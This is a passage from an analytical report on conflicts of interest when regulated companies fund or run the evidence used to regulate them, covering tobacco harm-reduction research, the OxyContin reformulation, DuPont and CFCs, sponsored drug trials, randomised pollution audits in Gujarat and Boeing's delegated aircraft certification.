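Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, tried to measure the connection between funding and opinion in the literature on replacing cigarettes with supposedly safer products. They searched four databases for articles from 1992 to July 2016, screened 4,816 abstracts and included 826 articles. Two investigators rated each article's position on a five-point scale from strongly in favour to strongly against, which they later reduced to three categories.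 An assistant who had not seen the articles' content recorded the disclosed funding and industry ties.

| Disclosed industry support | In favour | Neutral or mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (59 articles) | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| E-cigarettes (57) | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| Pharmaceuticals (124) | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| None | 41% | 10% | 49% |

Some articles had more than one kind of support and are counted more than once. Hendlin and colleagues excluded neutral articles and calculated that the odds of an article favoring harm reduction were 59 times higher if it had tobacco industry support. The 95% confidence interval started at 10 and had no upper limit, because only one article with tobacco industry support opposed harm reduction. The odds ratio was 21 for support from e-cigarette companies and 2.2 for support from drug companies.

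The association is strong and consistent with an earlier study. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* examined 404 publications and found that those with a declared conflict were about twice as likely to reach conclusions favourable to e-cigarettes. Hendlin and colleagues concluded that industry funding "strongly influenced" the acceptance of harm reduction, but their data cannot establish that. A tobacco company will naturally choose to fund researchers who already think e-cigarettes save lives. The money could then change how much they publish without changing their views.

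The drug companies' results also make it harder to see the money as a simple bribe. Those companies sell nicotine patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes, yet articles with their support tended to favour harm reduction. People who spend their careers helping smokers quit may be more likely both to attract drug company money and to support any alternative to cigarettes.

Also, an article isn't necessarily wrong because it supports harm reduction. About 60% of the articles were letters, commentaries and other pieces without new data, and Hendlin and colleagues did not grade the quality of the rest. Of the 18 randomised trials, 13 supported harm reduction. The raters may have known who funded an article when they judged its position, and articles whose authors hid their funding would have been put in the wrong group. The study does show that anyone who counted published opinions would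 have overestimated how far researchers agreed. The articles without industry support leaned slightly against harm reduction, but adding the industry-supported ones made the literature as a whole lean slightly in favour.

### Keeping the companies out

Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty goes further than disclosure by requiring member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under the official guidelines, governments should refuse voluntary contributions from tobacco companies but can accept legally required payments. Industry representatives cannot take part in the treaty's conferences. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so Article 5.3 does not bind the FDA.

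Harm reduction gave cigarette companies a reason to ask for a role in health policy again, because a company that sells a substitute can present itself to a health ministry as a partner, while one that sells only cigarettes has little to offer. In 2003 David Davies, a senior PMI executive, told an industry gathering that companies should "demand inclusion". Hendlin and colleagues quote the speech in their study of company strategy.

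Companies have also worked through other groups. The World Vapers' Alliance presents itself as a consumer movement. STOP cites a report in *The Times* that a public relations firm working with the alliance kept British American Tobacco executives informed about its campaigns. A source told the newspaper that the company used the alliance because "nobody's going to listen to a tobacco company". The lobbying organisation that created the alliance has denied an earlier report that British American Tobacco directed it.

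PMI met the same resistance when it moved into medicine. In 2021 it bought Vectura, a British company that develops inhaled drugs for asthma and other lung diseases, for about £1.1 billion. Lung charities and doctors objected that PMI would profit from treating illnesses that its cigarettes caused, and the organisers of some scientific meetings stopped dealing with Vectura. PMI sold the company in 2024 for £150 million up front plus up to £148 million in later payments, and said that Vectura would do better without the constraints and criticism of PMI's ownership. Those who boycotted Vectura did not require proof that PMI had interfered with any of its drugs, and the boycott also penalised scientists whose inhalers were as useful as before.

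Supporters of harm reduction worry about a similar but larger harm, that smokers may stay with cigarettes if they distrust everything a tobacco company sells. For e-cigarettes, at least, the evidence doesn't come only from the industry. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, found high-certainty evidence in its 2025 review that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, by roughly three or four extra quitters in every hundred. The trials are too short to settle the long-term risks. Even STOP accepts Cochrane's finding on quitting, though it points out that heated tobacco has no comparable evidence.

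Independent trials can't replace all company data, however. The manufacturer knows what is in the product and has the strongest reason to pay for expensive laboratory tests. (A regulator that refused AI developers' own tests would similarly lose most of the evidence about unreleased models.) But accepting company results on trust is risky. *New image, same tactics* cites an independent review of clinical trials sponsored by Juul, which found that the reports properly disclosed only 46% of the outcomes the researchers had planned to measure. Legg and colleagues suggest forcing tobacco companies to pay for research through a legal levy.

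### How the FDA judged the companies' evidence

The FDA accepts company studies but puts the burden of proof on the company. A manufacturer that wants to advertise a lower risk of disease must show that its product, "as actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. Congress created this test in the 2009 law that also banned "light" labels. The requirement to consider actual use addresses the weakness of the old smoking-machine tests, which didn't reproduce how people smoke.

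A claim of reduced exposure has to meet an easier standard. According to an FDA (2025) briefing for its advisers, the company must show that users take in substantially less of a harmful substance and that later studies are reasonably likely to find a substantial reduction in disease or death, but it doesn't have to prove that reduction first.

In December 2016, PMI applied to make reduced-risk claims for IQOS. The FDA's scientific advisers recommended against it, according to Tobacco Tactics' *PMI Promotion of IQOS Using FDA MRTP Order*. In July 2020 the agency decided that IQOS did not meet the reduced-risk standard but could carry a reduced-exposure claim, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Grants IQOS Exposure Claim*. PMI could tell smokers that IQOS heats tobacco without burning it, that this greatly reduces the production of harmful chemicals, and that switching completely to IQOS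 reduces the body's exposure to them. It could not call the product "safer" or "FDA approved", the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes.

The distinction makes scientific sense, since a smaller dose of some poisons does not guarantee less disease, but a smoker reading an advertisement may well miss it. PMI had already blurred a similar distinction after the FDA allowed it to sell IQOS in 2019. Tobacco in Australia's *Advertising and promotion of heated tobacco products* cites an analysis which found that the company's marketing implied the agency had endorsed the device.

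There was little recent American experience with IQOS when the claim came up for renewal, because a patent dispute had interrupted sales for two years and they resumed only in March 2025. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argued in its *Comments to FDA on IQOS MRTP renewal* (2025) that independent studies contradicted PMI's account of how people used IQOS, and that most users would not get the promised reduction in exposure. R Street (2025), a free-market policy institute, supported renewal. The FDA renewed the claim on 17 April 2026 and again limited it to reduced exposure (FDA, *Modified Risk Granted Orders*).

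Oral products have done better. Swedish Match won permission in 2019 to make a reduced-risk claim for its General snus, which the FDA (2024) later renewed. On 30 June 2026 the FDA (2026) allowed the same claim for 20 ZYN pouches, so PMI can advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer and stroke.

FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) sets out the evidence, much of which came from the company. Of 42 harmful or potentially harmful substances, 36 were too scarce in ZYN to measure. In a study in Sweden, 198 healthy adults used pouches, snus, cigarettes or no tobacco, and the company compared the levels of toxic chemicals in their blood and urine. Pouch users had levels similar to those of people who used no tobacco and lower than those of smokers. The 14-day study did not assign people to groups at random. For the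 long-term diseases named in the claim, the FDA relied on studies of snus users and accepted the company's argument that snus and pouches were similar enough.

That is a strong case that ZYN is less dangerous than smoking, but the evidence that advertising this will improve public health is much weaker. In the company's own study, seeing the claim did not change smokers' intentions to use ZYN, and the FDA's advisers expected it to change smokers' behaviour very little. Many people use both pouches and cigarettes. FDA reviewers also noted concerns that the marketing seemed to target younger adults, who did not fully match the profile of smokers. The agency still judged that the likely benefit to smokers who completely switched outweighed the risk to others. It pointed out that some smokers had switched without seeing any claim, and that only 1.7% of middle and high school students reported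 using pouches in 2025.

The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN (2026), said the decision undermined the FDA's mission. Colliver (2026) reported in *FDA Clears Zyn* that University of California researchers had warned of a new generation of users. In August the FDA (2026) authorised the sale of 11 stronger ZYN pouches, with 9 or 11 milligrams of nicotine each, compared with 3 or 6 in the earlier range.

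The ZYN claim expires after five years, and the FDA can withdraw it sooner if, for example, many more young people take up the product. Until then, Swedish Match must monitor whether customers give up cigarettes or use them alongside ZYN, and report the results to the agency.

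## OxyContin and CFCs, two makers that turned against their own older product

Philip Morris International sells nicotine pouches alongside its cigarettes. Purdue Pharma and DuPont went further and came to support government action against hazardous products of their own. Purdue, which made the prescription opioid painkiller OxyContin, did so after it had put a replacement on sale. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners but damaged the ozone layer, and it supported government action while its substitutes were still years away.

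A company that owns the remedy for a harmful older product can profit from a rule against that product. The remedy often costs more, so customers keep buying the old product for as long as anyone sells it. The rule removes that competition, including cheap copies made by rivals. A company's support for a rule, including an AI developer's support for legislation, is therefore weak evidence that the rule will help the public, but it isn't evidence that the rule is bad. DuPont stood to gain from the treaty on CFCs, and the treaty helped the ozone layer recover.

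### Purdue's patent timetable

An OxyContin tablet releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Purdue began selling it in 1996, and people soon found that they could crush a tablet and swallow, snort or inject the powder to get the whole dose at once. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction. To deter tampering, Purdue eventually introduced a harder tablet that turned gummy when crushed and formed a gel in water.

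*Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses internal documents released through lawsuits to study why Purdue developed this tablet. It traces Purdue's interest to a patent dispute. Endo, a rival drug company, applied in 2000 to sell a generic copy of OxyContin. In January 2004 a federal judge ruled that Purdue could not enforce its patents because it had misled the patent office. A month later the consulting firm McKinsey, which was advising Purdue to cut most of its research, identified an abuse-resistant OxyContin as a promising project, with estimated peak US sales of about $2.9 billion.

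But a patent on the new tablet would not stop other companies from copying the old one. In January 2005 a McKinsey consultant, Brian Stolz, wrote in an email that "Oxy in its current form will go generic". He thought the new version would keep generics out only if the FDA required all oxycodone products to resist abuse. Purdue won its appeal in February 2006, and Endo agreed to stop selling its copy by the end of that year. Purdue then slowed its work on the new tablet until 2009. By then, the FDA had become stricter about opioids.

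This sequence looks much more like a defence of sales than an urgent response to overdoses. Purdue also waited until 2012 to introduce the new tablet in Canada, when its patents there expired, and then lobbied for a law to make such tablets compulsory. Still, DiMario and colleagues had an incomplete archive and acknowledge they can't rule out other motives. Some independent researchers also saw promise in making opioids harder to misuse. In 1982 the maker of Talwin, another opioid, added an ingredient that blocked the high from injecting it, and misuse fell sharply, although cheaper heroin may have been part of the reason.

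### How the FDA kept generics out

In September 2009 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 4 for the new tablet. According to BioCentury's *OxyContin oxycodone regulatory update* (2009), they did not think it was necessarily safer but agreed that laboratory tests suggested less potential for abuse. An FDA review that December, which the consumer group Public Citizen quoted in later testimony, warned that the tablet would not protect people who overdosed by swallowing too many tablets whole. The FDA approved it in April 2010. In August Purdue stopped shipping the original without announcing it publicly and sold the new version at the same price.

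Generic manufacturers can rely on the FDA's approval of the original drug instead of repeating its clinical trials, unless the original left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Several parties therefore asked the FDA to decide why Purdue had withdrawn the old OxyContin. Purdue wanted the FDA to find that safety was the reason. In March 2013 it asked the agency to cancel the approval for the old tablet and waived its right to a hearing.

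The FDA agreed on 16 April 2013. Karst (2013), in *Opioid Spring” Blossoms*, notes that an OxyContin patent was due to expire that day, which could have allowed generics. In its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013), the FDA concluded that the two versions relieved pain equally well but the old one was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The laboratory evidence was good. The new tablet resisted crushing and dissolving, and experienced drug users liked it less when they snorted it. The studies of abuse in the community were weaker, and the FDA wrote that they "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in snorting and injecting.

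Purdue sold the old tablet for 14 years and did not argue that it was too dangerous for anyone to sell until it had a replacement. The FDA's decision was still defensible, because generic copies would have put easily crushed tablets back on the market. Nor did the agency simply favour brand-name companies. It refused when Endo, which had its own crush-resistant opioid, Opana ER, asked for the same ruling against generic copies of the older version. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes in *FDA Finalizes Decision* that generic copies of Opana ER were already on sale, a difference the agency did not cite.

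### From OxyContin to heroin

The change to OxyContin coincided with a crackdown on Florida's "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely, and with new state systems for tracking prescriptions. To separate its effect from these, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) used a national survey to compare states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

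Heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states followed nearly identical paths before 2010, then rose more in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new tablet reduced OxyContin misuse, heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people. A full point is a very large change, since few people misused OxyContin. But even a one-standard-deviation difference in earlier misuse meant 0.57 extra heroin deaths per 100,000, when the national rate in 2010 was 1.0. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new tablet could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in the national heroin death rate between 2010 and 2013. That figure is an extrapolation, but the state comparison held up when they left out Florida and controlled for other drug policies. Other researchers have objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Deaths had risen slightly from 2007, but that doesn't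 explain why the increase became so steep in 2010.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked for turning points in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths. They fitted one trend before each possible date from 2009 to 2011 and another after it, then chose the date at which the trends differed most clearly. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths began rising sharply in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downturn at that point. They also divided states into four groups by earlier oxycodone supply and heroin deaths, and found that heroin deaths rose most where both had been high.

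Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Their test did not detect a change in the trend of combined deaths, but those deaths grew more slowly in three of the four groups. Alpert and colleagues likewise found no clear net effect on overdose deaths, and their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might prevent people from starting to misuse opioids in the long run. In the first few years, though, it seems to have changed which drug killed people much more than it reduced the number of deaths.

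In September 2020 the FDA's advisers finally reviewed four studies of the new tablet's effects that the agency had required from Purdue. The Hospitalist (2020) reports the results:

| Evidence | Result after the change | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people evaluated for drug problems or entering treatment | Snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% against comparison drugs | Most advisers who saw a benefit relied on this study |
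| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposure fell by up to 28% | FDA could not separate the tablet's effect from wider trends |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% against comparison drugs | FDA found the results mixed and not compelling |
| Insurance claims for about 957,000 patients | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | Only one adviser thought the tablet reduced overdoses |

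The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting. People could still swallow several tablets, so only two advisers thought it had reduced OxyContin abuse overall. One adviser, Michael Sprintz, worried that such products gave doctors "a false sense of security", much as low-tar ratings had reassured smokers. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that FDA staff were unsure whether the tablet had any net benefit to public health.

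The FDA's 2009 review recorded its advisers' view that a study of abuse in the community was essential to judging the tablet's value. The agency ruled out generics seven years before its advisers reviewed the required studies. Meanwhile, five states had passed laws requiring insurers to cover abuse-deterrent drugs.

### DuPont before and after the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's.

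*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes DuPont's early response. DuPont and other companies spent $3–5 million on academic research while DuPont lobbied to delay regulation for two or three years. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but also warned that the industries using CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax, a CFC customer, nevertheless announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in aerosol sprays. Other companies followed, and the US government moved to ban non-essential aerosol uses. The lost sales left American CFC manufacturers with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

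By the late 1970s DuPont scientists had found several possible substitutes for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist them. Then official estimates of future ozone loss fell, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. McKinsey described much the same obstacle to Purdue in 2005.

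In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far worse than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management accepted their advice that output should not grow, and that September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

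A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It would freeze CFC production at 1986 levels and then halve use by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont supported the treaty partly because it feared faster cuts under American law, but it still argued that science justified only a limit, with no immediate reduction.

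DuPont changed position again in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although substitutes for key uses were at least five years away.

### Science or money?

DuPont said it had followed the evidence. In its 1986 position statement, the company explained that it had favoured waiting because any ozone loss was expected to be gradual and scientists would soon know more. DuPont official Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The dates partly support DuPont's account, since the company changed position soon after major findings in both 1986 and 1988.

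Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money mattered more than DuPont admitted. Ordinary CFCs were barely profitable, but the company expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price, with few competitors able to make them. Refrigerator makers would tolerate the higher price because coolant was a small part of their costs. DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs so that customers would switch. It had chosen this direction in 1986, while scientists were still debating what caused the ozone hole, so its 1988 announcement mostly sped up an existing plan.

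Profit alone doesn't explain DuPont's change of position, because the EPA's 1980 proposal would also have created a market for expensive substitutes, and DuPont fought it. The ozone hole later made strict regulation likely, and a treaty could also bind European producers, who had gained market share when the United States restricted aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that scientific knowledge, political pressure and profit were all necessary. They infer much of DuPont's motive from what the company stood to gain, and have nothing as direct as Stolz's email about OxyContin.

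DuPont's later behaviour strengthens the case that its interests affected how it presented the science. It had once stressed uncertainty, but in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. Yet it resisted restrictions on its own substitutes, including HCFCs, which still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. DuPont hoped HCFCs would meet up to 40% of future demand, and argued that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and taxed some of the extra profit companies could make as CFCs became scarce.

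### Why the CFC rules worked better

Scientists outside DuPont could measure the damage from CFCs. Soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, research aircraft found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone. Governments could then tighten the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Independent economists also used death records to study OxyContin, but published their results five years after the FDA had ruled out generics.

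The treaty also restricted ozone-depleting chemicals no matter who made them, so DuPont could not comply by redesigning its product and keeping the same hazard. The FDA's 2013 decision covered one company's discontinued tablet. It did not require the replacement to reduce addiction or overdoses, and it could not stop people from buying heroin. Most of the shift to heroin followed from Purdue's withdrawal of the old tablet in 2010, so the later ban on generics cannot have caused it. The ban's clearest effect was to protect Purdue from cheap competition.

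DuPont had no such protection. European and Japanese companies were also developing substitutes, and some customers found they needed no substitute chemical. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics manufacturers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Makers of generic OxyContin could still seek approval by a more expensive route, according to RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn* (2013), but they could not simply copy the old tablet.

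The CFC agreement also had drawbacks. Governments rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology, which left small producers in developing countries at a disadvantage. Another family of substitutes, HFCs, did not deplete the ozone layer but warmed the climate, as a DuPont scientist acknowledged in a later presentation (McFarland, in *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*).

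## When the maker runs or pays for the test in medicine, pollution control and aviation

The FDA left it to Purdue to study whether its new OxyContin tablet reduced abuse. That is normal in medicine, where drug companies run or pay for most of the trials that regulators rely on to approve drugs. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat pay the auditors who measure their pollution, and Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing aircraft on the US government's behalf. All three arrangements have produced misleading results. But drug testing works tolerably well despite the conflict of interest, and researchers in Gujarat tested a remedy in a randomised experiment.

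### Sponsored drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The previous version of the review, summarised in AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, covered 48 papers and gave 24% instead of 27%. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers gave usable figures on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

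Sponsored studies assigned patients to groups and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so careless research doesn't seem to explain the bias. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane concluded that the flaws covered by standard quality checklists could not explain the bias. A company can run an excellent trial and still favor its own drug by testing it against a weak rival or a poor dose of a good one. As with tobacco-funded research, much of the outcome depends on which questions researchers ask.

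Companies' trials could also succeed more often without any bias, if companies drop unpromising drugs early. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by examining cases where different parties had tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when someone else ran the same comparison. Drug quality can't explain this difference, and neither could any trial feature that Oostrom could observe. Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished, explained an important part of it.

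Sponsors also keep close control of the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academics entered the data without help from the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These were highly cited trials, and successful trials attract more citations, so both figures probably overstate how often results favour sponsors. Full protocols were available for 359 of the 409 trials in that comparison, but data were available to others for only 5.

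### What the FDA saw and the journals left out

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files to check what journals had told doctors about 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the results:

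| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs did beat the placebo in the FDA's files, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. In the journals the average was 0.41, about a third higher.

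Some of the missing trials had appeared in print in a way that hid their results. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own. Of these, 23 appeared in articles that pooled several trials, often to answer a different question. Only 5% of such articles reached a negative conclusion, and all of those conclusions were about safety. One trial appeared in 44 of these pooled articles.

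*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of the 52. Ten of those were presented as positive because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome. Five more reported the main result correctly but said in the abstract that the treatment worked. That left 10 of the 52 that a reader skimming the abstracts would have recognised as failures.

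*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

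The improvement was uneven. Every trial of the two newest drugs was published intact. Vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011, had seven trials, and the five that failed were never published. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine were published only as a single combined article with a positive result. The article got that result by handling dropouts differently from the main analysis in the FDA's files. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance.

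### Why company-run trials work tolerably well

The FDA receives the plan for a trial before the trial begins, so a company can't hide a failure from the agency or decide afterwards that some other outcome was the important one. Companies also submit data on individual patients, which lets the agency's statisticians rerun the analysis. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that this leaves much less room for distortion than a journal article does. The companies had the same conflict of interest in both cases, but they gave the regulator a far more accurate picture than they gave doctors.

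Trial registration was meant to give everyone else part of that protection. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state what they plan to measure, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear or the main outcome changes. The US government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies were quick to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

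Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, and they cite five other studies that also found signs of better reporting. But antidepressant makers faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials in the same years, and might have improved their reporting without the rules. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found that, among drug trials that companies had not registered in advance, the number of results jumped just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. That threshold is arbitrary, so honest reporting should not produce a jump there. The jump suggests that someone had adjusted the analysis or chosen which results to report.

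Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. By late 2021 the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected, and many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues would prefer journals to accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few major medical journals did.

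Registration also does not reveal what is in the patient records. GlaxoSmithKline's published trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents presented the drug as effective and well tolerated. Independent researchers who later obtained the raw data found that the drug had done no better than a placebo on any outcome the company had planned to measure, and that the published article had played down serious harms, including self-injury. A company can also register a trial correctly and still test its drug against a weak competitor.

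### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules are strict on paper. The board must recertify each audit team every two years and can disqualify an auditor who files false reports, and no audit firm may work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

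Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. The low prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

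- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

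For each pollutant, the researchers measured accuracy like this:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Each auditor's score was the midpoint between two averages, one of the gaps between the auditor's readings and the back-checks for water pollutants and the other of the same gaps for air pollutants. An auditor whose readings always matched the back-checks would score zero. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

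Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 73% of these factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. As in the unregistered drug trials, the reported results clustered on the favorable side of a threshold.

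Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but its auditors still placed 39% of factories just inside the particle limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems. The same firm reported more pollution at factories where the central fund paid than at factories that had hired it directly. So attracting more honest auditors does not fully explain the new system's success, and weeding out dishonest ones would probably have left much of the problem unsolved.

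About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

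The dirtiest factories did nearly all the cleaning up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the board was far more likely to punish extreme violations than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the factory was less than 50% over. Better information changed what factories did only where they expected the regulator to act on it. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they say these estimates are far from definitive.

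### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. It cannot separate their individual effects because every factory in the new system got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at factories in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a back-check at an old-system factory began to report more accurately at such factories, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

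Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Back-checks would be less effective if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still get business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the samples. This argument is persuasive, but it is not a result of the experiment.

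The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. The method would not transfer easily to every kind of audit. A second team can sample the same chimney, but a financial auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

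Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The FAA delegates much of this work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives check designs against the FAA's requirements on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. There are strong practical reasons for this, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do all the checking itself.

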